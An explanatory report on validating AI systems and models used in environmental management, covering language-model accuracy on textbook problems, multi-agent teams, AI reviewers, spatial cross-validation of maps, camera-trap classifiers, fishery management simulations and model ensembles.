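A milder failure did affect leading models. In one problem, they had to calculate how far from a chimney people could smell its emissions, using Turner's coefficients for the spread of the plume. In 23 written answers, the models used Briggs's coefficients instead, and 21 of those answers labelled them as Turner's. Most gave a distance of about 0.47 km instead of 0.54 km. Ran and colleagues left this problem out of their main evidence on the limits of models because both sets of coefficients are published fits to the same charts. The false label still matters for checking, because a review agent that had only the label and the result would have no reason to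 flag the answer.

Writing a program did not make the models much more accurate. GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 95.6% of the problems in prose and 97.6% in code, while DeepSeek-V4-flash without reasoning did slightly better in prose. A model with the wrong method often put the same method into its program. However, the program provides a record that somebody else can run and inspect.

The form of the question also affects how competent a checker seems. On a separate set of 670 questions, models scored 12 to 39 percentage points higher when they chose from four answers than when they had to calculate the answer, even after a correction for lucky guesses. Some models calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. A review agent that only has to choose the most plausible of several pollution estimates could therefore look reliable without being able to calculate any of them.

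These are textbook problems with a single answer, and each includes the data needed to solve it. The nitrogen mistake came from reading a table, which the test did not cover. That mistake would also be hard to notice, because a load 4.4 times too high is plausible for an ordinary polluted river. By contrast, wrong answers to one long cloud-physics problem differed by more than 40 orders of magnitude, and a reviewer could reject many of them at a glance.

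### Problems with one condition changed

The traps test whether a model still uses its usual method on a problem where that method no longer applies. The researchers made each trap by changing one detail of a problem so that the standard method gave a specific wrong answer. One original problem has an "east wind", which blows from the east. The trap version has an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east, so the air cools instead of warming. In 8 of 27 runs, the models got the size of the temperature change right but gave warming instead of cooling.

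In the hardest of the 67 traps, a familiar approximation no longer holds. The models solved these in only 42% of runs. In the clearest case, seven of the nine combinations of model and setting returned the exact wrong value that the researchers had predicted. A review agent that used the same approximation would probably confirm the mistake.

The low failure rates of the strongest models should be treated with some caution, because GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, proposed 62 of the 67 traps. The researchers also kept a trap only if a leading model could find the correct answer. They warn that these choices favour the strongest models, and they treat the 3% as a lower bound on how often such models fall for shortcuts. The gap between stronger and weaker models is better supported, because it also appears within model families that were not used to write the traps.

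### How a team's structure changes its errors

Ran and colleagues tested models one at a time. The main experiment on teams, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), used six general benchmarks, none of them environmental. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same tools and total computing budget, and tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark.

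In the simplest team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews the results. In a third, the agents debate until they agree. The table shows the share of tasks solved on four of the benchmarks, with some figures calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Coordinator | Debate |
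|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Teams did much better at financial analysis because agents could examine filings, news and other sources in parallel. They did much worse in the planning game, where each step depends on the one before. To craft one object, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the materials. A team with a coordinator used one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the object. Messages between agents took up computing budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

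Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that arises when coordination fails, not how much more common wrong answers became. Teams typically failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, but results varied widely. A coordinator cut the failure rate in financial analysis from 65% to 37%, while separate agents raised it in the planning game from 43% to 83%.

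Gathering evidence on ten rivers is probably like the financial task, because agents can work on each river in parallel. Calculating one river's nitrogen load and planning a response is more like the game, because each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The best models solve over 90% of textbook environmental calculations, so a larger team may make these less accurate, though this still needs to be tested on environmental work. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, but the researchers report that the same structures tended to do best with newer ones.

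A later theoretical paper, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), works out what a coordinator, or hub, can add if it receives every agent's output. Suppose n agents each handle one part of a job, each has a chance p of making an error, and the job fails if any error survives. If the hub catches a share d of the errors, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^n

If five agents each have a 5% error rate, the job fails 23% of the time when no errors are caught and 6% of the time when the hub catches three quarters of them.

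The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the hub catches the same share of errors in every part. The hub in this model finds errors by looking for inconsistencies. Suppose the five agents cover five rivers and all misread the same laboratory's heading. All five loads are then 4.4 times too high, but they are consistent with one another, so the hub doesn't detect the mistake. To find it, the hub would need the laboratory's table or an older measurement of one of the rivers.

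### Judges that may favour their own kind of answer

A review agent may also rate work like its own more highly than the work deserves, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve high marks. A fair test therefore needs answers known to be wrong. If an agent approved 30% of its own model's wrong answers and 15% of another model's equally serious errors, differences in quality could not explain the gap.

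Ran and colleagues designed their test to limit the influence of self-preference, though they did not measure it. A program graded the answers by comparing numbers, so a fluent explanation earned no credit. When models helped to build the test, no model certified material it had written. Models from three developers had to agree on each reference answer, which was also checked against the textbook's printed answer where there was one. An expert then reworked the calculation.

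The experts were needed because models from different developers can still make the same mistake. On one problem, 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value, exactly half the correct one, so a majority vote would have accepted it.

None of the environmental studies discussed here measures how much an AI reviewer favours work from its own model. An agency that wants to use one model for both calculation and review could test this cheaply by planting known errors in reports from that model and from others, then comparing how many of each the reviewer approves.

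### When AI has written the evidence

Access to the sources helps a review agent only if the sources are sound. Ammar and colleagues list contamination of the evidence base by AI-generated content among the main problems for AI in conservation decisions. They also warn of persuasive summaries that hide uncertainty and make it unclear who is responsible for a conclusion.

Suppose a field study finds that one restored wetland removed 30% of the nitrogen flowing into it during a wet year. An AI-written summary leaves out the wet year and reports that restored wetlands remove 30%. Two websites publish articles based on the summary. A calculation agent that searches the web then finds four sources for the figure, and a review agent that counts sources finds four in agreement. The review agent would have to trace each source back to its original data to discover that only one wetland was measured.

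Model collapse takes repeated rounds of training, but this kind of error can spread as soon as a search tool finds the page. If the agency publishes a wetland plan based on the agents' recommendation, the next search may return that plan as a fifth source for the same error.

Filtering out AI-written text is not a dependable remedy. Ammar and colleagues describe detection tools as unreliable at scale and note that OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. Even an accurate filter would sometimes keep a person's misquotation of a study and remove a model's correct summary.

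Ammar and colleagues instead recommend "living" evidence databases, which curators continually update, recording retractions, flagging suspect material and limiting the use of uncontrolled web pages. This reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it, and it takes staff time. Ammar and colleagues don't estimate how much of the conservation literature is AI-written, or report a case in which such text led to a harmful decision.

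Trials by Iyer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the design of the retrieval system matters a great deal. According to Ammar and colleagues, carefully designed systems retrieved information about as well as experts under controlled conditions. Off-the-shelf use of language models was unreliable, and there are concerns about uneven performance across languages and regions. Unlike the experiments on teams, these trials concern conservation, but they cover only the retrieval step. A system can find the right wetland study and still apply it to a river where wetlands work differently.

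### What AI checkers do well

One argument for AI checkers is that few agencies have the staff to recalculate every figure in every report, so many figures would otherwise go unchecked. Ran and colleagues, for example, used three models to audit the answers to 67 question templates that another research group had published. Two models looked for badly posed questions and two solved the problems without seeing the published answers, with one model doing both. The models flagged 21 templates. A closer review found that two of these had correct answers in a different unit. The other 19, more than a quarter of the set, had apparent faults.

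That audit worked well partly because the solvers could not see the answers they were checking. In the nitrogen example, the agency could give the review agent the laboratory's table and the flow record, have it calculate the load, and show it the first result only afterwards. The gap between 454 and 2,010 would then be obvious. Someone should still examine a disagreement before acting on it, because a difference in units can make a correct answer look wrong, as the two cleared templates show.

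Extra information can help a weak model more than a strong one. For 169 of the textbook problems, Ran and colleagues compared the original wording, which often supplied formulas and constants, with a version that left them out. Without reasoning, the small model Qwen-3.5-9B solved 88% of the originals and 69% of the others, while GPT-5.5 fell from 98% to 96%. A small checker with the agency's handbook of formulas might therefore do about as well as a much larger model without it, at least on routine calculations.

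Having models write code can also help. On a problem that requires both the size and direction of a moisture flow, six combinations of model and setting kept the correct sign in 14 of 18 runs when they wrote code, but in only 6 of 18 when they answered in prose. The researchers picked this problem as one of a few to illustrate failures in prose, so the average benefit is much smaller.

A language model doesn't get tired, but it can give different answers to the same question, so consistency is a weaker argument for using one as a checker than it may seem. DeepSeek-V4-flash without reasoning solved 91.5% of the problems in at least one of three runs, but only 69.5% in all three. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the figures were 99.5% and 94.7%. A finished program gives the same output for the same input, so ordinary software is usually the better choice when a check can be written as a fixed rule.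 For example, a program could reject any nitrate measurement whose record doesn't specify "as nitrate" or "as nitrogen". The language model could then be used for checks that are harder to write as rules, such as whether a study's conditions match the site.

An agency can also limit its losses from errors that every checker misses. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use a fallible prediction but guarantee a limit on the loss if it is wrong. Its introductory example, whether to rent or buy skis, applies equally to a pump that adds oxygen to a polluted lake. Suppose the pump costs $1,000 a day to rent or $100,000 to buy, and nobody knows how long the lake will need it. If a model predicts at least 100 days, the agency rents at first and buys on day 50. If the model predicts fewer, the agency waits until day 200 to buy. Compared with what it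 would have paid with perfect foresight, the agency pays at most 1.5 times as much if the prediction is right and at most three times as much if it is wrong, however large the error.

An agency that ignored the prediction and bought on day 100 would never pay more than twice the ideal amount, so using the prediction raises the worst-case cost but lowers the cost when the prediction is right. The guarantee covers this particular decision and a numerical prediction. Zhao and colleagues stress that using a language model's output in such a system carries no guarantee without a new model of the problem and a proof. Most recommendations from a chain of agents, such as where to restore a wetland, have neither such a model nor a proof.

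## What must be validated: the model, the decision and the whole loop

Without a proof like the one for the lake pump, an agency must rely on validation, which means testing a system against evidence that its builders did not use, under the conditions in which it will operate. The agency can test the model by checking its predictions in new places and at new times. It can test the decision by asking whether the model's errors would change what a manager does. It can test the whole loop by running observation, decision and action together for many years, usually in simulation. A system's passing one of these tests is weak evidence that it will pass the others. The fishery forecaster's first prediction was only about 5% too high, but the fish were gone in year 13.

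### Why randomly held-out data flatter a map

In cross-validation, researchers divide their data into parts called folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested it on every fold. Most researchers divide the data at random, so almost every test point has a near neighbour in the training data. Because places close together tend to be alike, a model can score well by giving the test point roughly its neighbour's value.

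Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how much this matters for maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. They used inventories from logging concessions in five central African countries, covering 11.8 million trees, and averaged the results over one-kilometre squares. They trained a model to predict biomass from 36 variables describing climate, terrain, soil and the light the forest reflects to satellites. R² in the table is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

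| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 geographic clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, just the average of the training data | – | 82 |

The model seems to explain half the variation in biomass when tested with random folds, but when whole clusters are left out, it is barely better than predicting the average.

To test how well the model predicted far from its training data, the researchers also removed all training data within a chosen distance of each test square. R² was about 0.50 with nothing removed, 0.15 when the nearest training square was about 50 km away, and near zero beyond 100 km. A second model that used only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. The 36 variables had apparently served as a proxy for location. When the researchers used them to predict a square's coordinates, the typical error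 was only about 25 km.

A standard check for geographic patterns in the model's errors found nothing wrong. The problem also occurs outside forest mapping. A global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) had an R² of 0.86 in cross-validation with random folds, and Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 from the same data using coordinates alone.

### The dispute over the remedy

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that leaving out whole regions is also misleading. They prefer to test the map with a new probability sample, in which every square of the map has a known chance of being selected for a field visit. The visited squares may lie close to the training data without harming the test, because on average the sample includes near and distant squares in the same proportions as the map.

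They used a simulation to compare the alternatives for agencies that can't afford new fieldwork. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so that they could calculate a model's real error, and drew 500 training samples under each of three designs. Random folds estimated the error almost correctly when the training squares were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when the squares were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated it under all three designs.

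Both camps therefore agree that random folds overstate the accuracy of maps made from clustered data, which is what most ecological databases contain. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on where people will use the predictions. Suppose a biomass model has a typical error of 57 tonnes per hectare close to the field plots and 82 far from them. The typical error for the whole map is about 60 if 90% of the map is close to a plot, and about 78 if only 20% is. For both maps, random folds would give an estimate near 57 and a strict spatial test would give one near 82.

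Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose a test that chooses the folds so that the distances between test points and training points resemble those between the map's squares and the training points. They repeated the Amazon simulation with two more sampling designs and report that methods of this type were the most reliable across the sampling designs. Linnenbrink had helped to develop the method they used, so a comparison by an outside group would be useful. The test also has a limit that Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, had already pointed out for spatial tests in general. If all the field data come from one small region, no choice of folds can reproduce the long distances on a global map, and nobody can estimate the map's accuracy without new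 data.

The debate has had some effect on recent biomass studies. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* tested its models on whole geographic clusters. *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest*, which maps biomass across Africa, reports an R² of 0.70 against field plots and 0.85 against laser measurements from aircraft. It warns that the higher figure may be too optimistic because the laser measurements were made near the training data.

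### Where a map should stay blank

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how accuracy varies across the map. A model trained in lowlands will still produce a number for a mountain top that looks as precise as any other. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, suggest marking an "area of applicability", where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

Their method compares environmental conditions instead of distances on the ground. It puts all the variables on a common scale and gives more weight to those that the model relies on most. For each square, it finds the training point with the most similar conditions and calculates

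dissimilarity = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

A square with the same conditions as a training point scores 0. In the paper's example, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the score is 1.07. To set the cut-off, the method scores each training point the same way, comparing it only with training points from other folds, and takes the value that 95% of these scores fall below. Later versions include some refinements for outliers. Squares above the cut-off are outside the area, and the map should show them as blank or grey.

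Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% level by testing six cut-offs on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe for which they knew the true values. At that level, the real error inside the area was on average almost the same as the cross-validation error, while the error outside it was considerably higher. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software that applies the method and can also show how many training points support each prediction.

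The method can't detect a variable that the model lacks. Ploton and colleagues limited their distance test to squares whose conditions fell within the range of the training data, and the predictions still failed beyond 100 km. A map of applicability might well have included many of those squares. The method also shows only where the cross-validation error should apply, so an agency that used random folds on clustered data would be applying an error estimate that was already too low.

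Leaving unreliable areas of a map blank is most useful when another model will take the map as input. Meyer and Pebesma's later article describes a chain of such models. A widely used set of global soil maps took modelled climate maps as input, and the soil maps were then used to map nematodes and the potential for new forest. Each team treated the earlier predictions as measurements. If the climate maps had shown which squares were unreliable, the later teams could have left those squares out.

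### Unfamiliar cameras and microphones

Classifiers have the same weakness as maps. A fixed camera photographs the same bushes thousands of times, and a classifier can learn to associate the bushes with the animals that usually pass them. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites an experiment with images from Canadian parks in which the best model correctly identified 95.6% of images from locations in its training data and 68.7% from new ones.

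Test images that also appear in the training data can inflate a model's score too. When Fergus assembled 21,640 British camera-trap images to test a classifier, he found that 1,039 of them, or 4.8%, were already in his training archive. He removed every sequence that contained one. Large public collections share many sources, so an agency that tests a model on one could easily include training images without noticing.

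A New Zealand project on possum calls exposed a weakness that ordinary testing had missed. Hunters who have removed most of an area's possums use sound recorders to find the last few, and each false alarm can send a team to a remote valley for nothing. *Teaching Ai to recognise possum calls* (AUT, 2026) describes how Akbar Ghobakhlou's team at Auckland University of Technology reduced these false alarms. They played possum calls to BirdNET, a classifier that knows more than 6,000 bird species but no possums. BirdNET had to label every possum as a bird, so its answers showed which birds sounded most like possums to a machine. The team then added recordings of those birds to the training data as examples of non-possum sounds.

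On recordings like those used in training, the models trained with and without the extra bird calls performed about equally well. On unfamiliar recordings from native forest, the models trained without them produced hundreds of false possum detections, far more than the others. A team that ran only the first test would have had no reason to choose one over the other. The account gives no exact error rates, and the method missed at least one possible source of confusion, because BirdNET didn't pick out the ruru, a native owl that calls at night as possums do. Ghobakhlou says the system needs more field testing before wide use.

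### From labels to estimates

A manager can't judge whether a classifier is good enough from its accuracy alone, even if the figure is fair, because that depends on the use. In *BAD*, Ciapponi, Martinez Balvanera and colleagues (2026) built a bat detector small enough for a battery-powered recorder. On recordings from new places, it rejected 99.4% of the noise but kept only 65.3% of the bat calls. Losing a third of the calls hardly matters for a common bat that calls all night, but a rare bat that flies past once has about one chance in three of going unrecorded.

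Several studies have therefore compared ecological estimates made from AI labels with estimates made from expert labels for the same photographs. Whytock, Koumba Pambo and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, trained a classifier on images from central African forests and tested it on 23,868 images from 227 new camera locations in Gabon. Its top label was correct for about 78% of the images. Yet the estimates from AI labels matched those from expert labels for the number of species per camera, the daily activity patterns of the four species tested, and occupancy (the estimated share of sites that a species uses) for three of four species. Discarding uncertain labels improved the estimates of activity and occupancy but not the species counts.

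A classifier that is wrong about one image in five can do this well because, as on King Island, missing an animal in one photograph does little harm if the classifier recognises it in another. If an antelope appears in ten photographs at a site and the classifier has an independent 22% chance of missing it in each, the chance of missing it in all ten is less than one in a million. The classifier still has a 22% chance of missing an animal that appears only once.

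Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, tested when the agreement breaks down. They used 82,300 labelled images from the Maasai Mara in Kenya and 40,308 from around Bardia National Park in Nepal, and degraded the training data by swapping labels or removing images. The estimated number of species remained reliable with up to 10% of the training labels wrong, or with half the training images removed. Estimates of occupancy and activity patterns were more sensitive to these changes, especially for less common or similar-looking species. The choice among four neural networks made no difference, so the researchers advise projects to spend their time on clean labels.

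The 2026 study by Thornton and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Ecology* used a general classifier at three sites and compared models of where each mammal lives, based on either AI or expert labels. According to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the results were "remarkably similar" for most species, including the relationships with elevation and other conditions. The summary doesn't include the number or names of the species that were exceptions.

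The studies agree on common, distinctive species and on simple counts of species. They are less certain about rare species and look-alikes, which are often the ones a conservation agency most needs to know about, and the tests probably understate this uncertainty. The ecological comparison by Bevan and colleagues excluded species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test images. Their test images also came from the same cameras as the training images, only at a different time, so the comparison is weak evidence about new locations, where the Gabon test is stronger.

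Expert labels can also be wrong. Experts had marked one very dark image from the African data as empty, but the classifier labelled it as a red duiker, a small antelope. When the researchers brightened the image, they could see the duiker.

### From estimates to decisions

All three comparisons evaluate only the estimate, but a manager's action may depend on whether that estimate is above or below a threshold. Suppose an agency closes a forest to logging when a species occupies less than 30% of its sites. If expert labels give 60% and AI labels give 70%, the forest stays open despite the 10-point error. But if expert labels give 29% and AI labels give 32%, a 3-point error keeps open a forest that should have been closed. To test the decision, an evaluator would apply the agency's actual rule to the estimates from both sets of labels, count how often the action differs, and weigh the consequences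 of each kind of mistake.

Such a test can also show that a classifier's labels are accurate but too broad for the decision that depends on them. British law protects red squirrels and treats grey squirrels as an invasive species. DeepFaune, a classifier developed by French researchers, labels both as "squirrel". Fergus found that it was right for 91.4% of his test images if such broad labels counted as correct, but for only 56.5% if the answer had to be as specific as British users need. Only the second figure is relevant to a feeder that gives contraceptives to grey squirrels and has to keep out red ones.

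### Testing a catch rule on simulated fish

A decision that is right this year may still do harm if an agency repeats it for twenty. Fisheries scientists have tested whole loops for decades with a method called management strategy evaluation, which works as follows:

1. The scientists simulate a "true" fish stock, whose size the rest of the system never sees directly.
2. They simulate a survey of that stock, with the noise, bias and delay of a real survey.
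3. The assessment method turns the survey results into an estimate.
4. The catch rule turns the estimate into a catch limit.
5. A simulated fleet takes its catch from the true stock, the remaining fish breed, and the next year begins with a new survey.

The scientists run this cycle over decades, many times, with different random errors and different assumptions about the fish. They then keep only the rules that meet targets agreed in advance.

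The invented fishery from earlier, now counted perfectly every year, shows why the different assumptions matter. The table gives the long-run stock and yearly catch under two catch rules for each of three possible growth rates.

| True growth rate | Stock and catch if the fleet takes 20% | Stock and catch if it takes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,000 and 1,000 | 7,500 and 750 |
| 0.3 | 3,330 and 670 | 6,670 and 670 |
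| 0.2 | Both fall towards zero | 5,000 and 500 |

A team that believed in a growth rate of 0.4 and simulated only that rate would choose the 20% rule. If the true rate is 0.2, that rule reduces a stock of 5,000 fish to about 1,600 after 20 years. A team that required at least 2,000 fish at all three growth rates would therefore reject it. The lower rule gives a quarter less catch than the 20% rule if the growth rate is 0.4, but the same catch from twice as many fish if the rate is 0.3.

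One rule in use sets catch limits for southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish that heavy fishing had reduced to roughly 5% of its original breeding stock by about 2010. The international commission that manages it adopted its first fully tested rule in 2011 and replaced it in 2019 with the Cape Town Procedure, which combines longline catch rates with two genetic measurements. For one, scientists take tissue from young fish, release them and later look for the same DNA in the catch. For the other, they estimate the number of adults from how often they find parents and offspring, or half-siblings, among the sampled fish. The procedure sets limits for three years at a time and can change them by no more than 3,000 tonnes.

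To pass, the rule had to bring the breeding stock to 30% of its original level by 2035 in at least half of the simulations, and to 20% in at least 70% of them. These targets are a compromise with the fishing industry, since up to half of the simulated futures could miss the 30% level. By 2020 the commission's scientists estimated that the stock had recovered to about 20%. The recovery can't be attributed to the rules alone, because countries also tightened their control of illegal catches.

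A loop test covers only the errors that somebody thought to simulate. The tuna commission's scientists had developed an earlier rule by 2005. Evidence then emerged of large unreported catches over many years, which cast doubt on the data behind the simulations, and the rule never came into use. The commission now has its scientists check each year whether anything has happened outside the tested conditions. If it has, they can advise the commission to depart from the rule.

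An agency could test a chain of AI systems in the same way, with simulated wallabies in place of the tuna and the real classifier's error rates in the survey step. Those error rates should come from unfamiliar locations. If the simulation assumed 95.6% accuracy but the classifier achieved 68.7% in the field, the agency would be testing a different system from the one it planned to run.

### Models that fit equally well and disagree

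A loop test also needs a believable simulation of nature, which may be its weakest part. Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, tested how much such simulations can learn from data. They used daily video counts of each species in 110 microcosms, small laboratory containers where three to five species of single-celled animals lived together for 19 days. Few agencies have data this good for a real ecosystem.

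The researchers fitted a standard model in which each species has its own growth rate and any two species can help or harm each other. With five species, the model has 35 numbers to estimate. Many combinations of these numbers fitted the records about equally well, so the team collected 500 well-fitting models for each microcosm.

The researchers then simulated an intervention that steadily reduced one species, and used each model to predict whether the other species would increase or decrease over the next three days. They counted a prediction as clear if at least 85% of the models agreed. For 91% of the interventions, there was no clear prediction. The models agreed on whether two species were competitors, partners, or predator and prey in fewer than 1% of cases.

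The models also did badly at simple forecasts. When the researchers fitted them to the first 18 days and predicted day 19, none of the 50 best models for any microcosm came within 25% of the right number for every species. The models also did poorly compared with assuming that day 19 would be the same as day 18.

The study didn't test the interventions in the laboratory, so it shows that the models disagree but not which are wrong. All 500 models share one mathematical form, and the data came from undisturbed containers. Data from experiments that removed a species would probably rule out many of the models, because a competitor and a predator respond differently when the other species disappears. An agency that first tries an intervention on a small scale would collect this kind of evidence.

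The result is most damaging to plans that rest on a single best-fitting model. Management strategy evaluation can tolerate some disagreement between models, because it looks for a rule that performs acceptably under many of them and adjusts as new surveys arrive. That works for a catch limit, which the agency can lower next year, but much less well for releasing a new predator on an island. If half the models predict that the release would save a native bird and half that it would wipe the bird out, monitoring may reveal the mistake only when it is too late to reverse.

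### How many error-free encounters are enough

Field trials avoid the need to simulate nature, but showing that a harmful error is rare takes a lot of data. Suppose an agency will approve a smart trap only if it mistakes a protected bird for a pest in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. If the true error rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent encounters would be

0.999^n

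The agency wants this chance to be 5% or less, so that a clean record would be unlikely for a trap that bad. This requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = about 2,995

So the trap needs about 3,000 encounters without an error. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. For the 0.8% error rate that the weka in the earlier model could survive, about 370 error-free encounters would be enough. Even a perfect record over the 528 passes by Tasmanian devils in the Felixer trials would show only that the error rate was below about 0.6%.

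A single error in the trial raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters. Even a trap with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without an error. An agency that wants to approve such traps has to plan a longer trial that allows a few errors.

The encounters also have to be independent. Suppose 30 birds each visit the trap 100 times, and a few of them, perhaps the juveniles, are always hard to recognise. If the correlation between visits by the same bird is only 0.1, the 3,000 visits carry about as much information as 275 independent ones, enough to show an error rate below about 1.1%. Twenty traps that each receive one weka visit a week would need almost three years to record 3,000 visits, so evaluators will be strongly tempted to count every photograph as a separate encounter.

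Validating a whole loop is much harder, because following one forest for ten years yields only one result. If an agency ran its system in ten separate forests and no native population collapsed, the true risk of collapse per forest could still be as high as 26%. Evidence about loops therefore has to come mostly from simulation, and monitoring has to continue after the system goes into use.

### The ozone hole and the second instrument

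That monitoring needs an instrument that doesn't depend on the system's assumptions. In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had dropped sharply. The October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, a normal level, in the early 1970s to about 200 in 1984. The team used a spectrophotometer, a ground instrument of a 1920s design that measures ozone by comparing wavelengths of sunlight. They had replaced the old device in 1982, and the new one also gave low readings.

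A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. The scientists who ran the instrument say its software marked readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to the popular story that it discarded them as errors and so NASA missed the hole. By their account, the team noticed in 1984 that many readings over Antarctica from October 1983 had been marked, and compared them with data from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. The station's figure was wrong, but it made the satellite look faulty, so the team spent months checking the satellite data. The team had already submitted the finding to a conference when the British paper came out.

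The marking rule slowed the discovery because it treated the most important readings as the least trustworthy. An agency whose software sets aside "impossible" wildlife counts runs the same risk, and would benefit from having someone check how many it sets aside each month. But a second instrument can mislead too, as the cod survey did in 1986. Readings from the South Pole station delayed the right conclusion, which readings from Halley confirmed. The satellite then measured the size of the hole, which no ground station could have done, and showed that it covered most of the continent.

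## When several models are better than one, and when they share the same mistake

The ground instrument at Halley could confirm the ozone hole because it measured ozone differently from the satellite. An agency with only one source of data often tries to get a similar check by running several models on it and taking a vote or an average. Such a combination, called an ensemble, reduces errors when the models make different mistakes, but if they all make the same mistake, it remains and their agreement makes it look better supported.

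### How much a vote or an average gains

Suppose three classifiers each decide whether a photograph shows a wallaby. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and the agency goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or three of them are wrong together is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three fail on the same photographs, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. A vote can even do harm. Over 100 photographs, the three classifiers make 30 errors in total. If the errors always come in pairs, with two classifiers wrong about a photograph and the third right, the majority is wrong about 15 photographs.

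For averages of numerical estimates, the benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If N models have equally large random errors and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as good as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones. If each is typically off by 100 wallabies, their average is typically off by about 80, compared with 32 for ten independent models. More models of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here. Two models with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth 1.8, which is more than all ten.

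The formula applies to errors that vary from one case to the next. A bias that all the models share remains in their average at full size, as it did in the drone counts of crocodiles.

### What models can have in common

Two models with different names can share a good deal. The table gives examples for a wallaby count.

| What the models share | A mistake both could make | A check that could reveal it |
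|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both miss young wallabies because few appear in the training photographs | A person labels a sample without seeing the models' answers |
| Architecture | Both shrink the photographs and lose distant animals | A detector works on the full-size photographs |
| Sensor | The camera didn't fire, so neither model has a photograph | Observers count animals at night with a thermal camera |
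| Assumptions | Both population models assume that no animals leave the area | Researchers track marked animals |
| Developer | Both follow one team's labelling guide, which treats two species as one | Another team labels the test images |

Changing only one of these may achieve little. When Bevan and colleagues compared four neural networks trained on the same photographs, the choice of network made no difference to the ecological estimates. Two classifiers that share only a camera would still both miss any animal the camera missed.

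### The family tree of climate models

Climate scientists have studied shared ancestry among models in more detail than ecologists seem to have. Modelling centres run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and researchers often average the results with equal weight for each model. But centres also borrow one another's code, which is sensible because rewriting a working model from scratch is slow and introduces new faults.

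Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, traced the origins of climate models' code. According to the science magazine Eos, they covered 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in three phases of CMIP, and focused on the code for the atmosphere, where the treatment of clouds causes much of the uncertainty about future warming. The models came from 38 centres, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Science Brief 42* (2024), but Kuma and colleagues identified only 12 main families. Models in the same family often behaved alike.

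A family of models can gain influence just by having more members. The *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks’* (2022) lists three entries from the CCM family in the third phase of CMIP, 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth. Some of these are the same model at a different resolution. CMIP as a whole also grew, so the family's share of entries rose less steeply than its count.

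One remedy is to give each family of models equal weight and split that weight among its members. Suppose eight related models predict 4 °C of warming, an unrelated model predicts 3 °C and another predicts 2 °C. The average is 3.7 °C if each model has equal weight, and 3 °C if each family does. Kuma and colleagues found that weighting by family or by shared code partly removed the differences between the fifth and sixth phases in cloud effects and in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. This suggests that some of the apparent change between the phases came from the mix of models.

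Family weighting can also give some models too little weight. The largest family may be large because its code is good, and a model that a centre has mostly rewritten should count for more than a fraction of a model. Separate ancestry doesn't guarantee independence either, because unrelated teams read the same papers and adjust their models to the same observations. An agency that combines ecological models could at least ask each supplier what its model was built from before counting it separately.

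### Shared mistakes among language models

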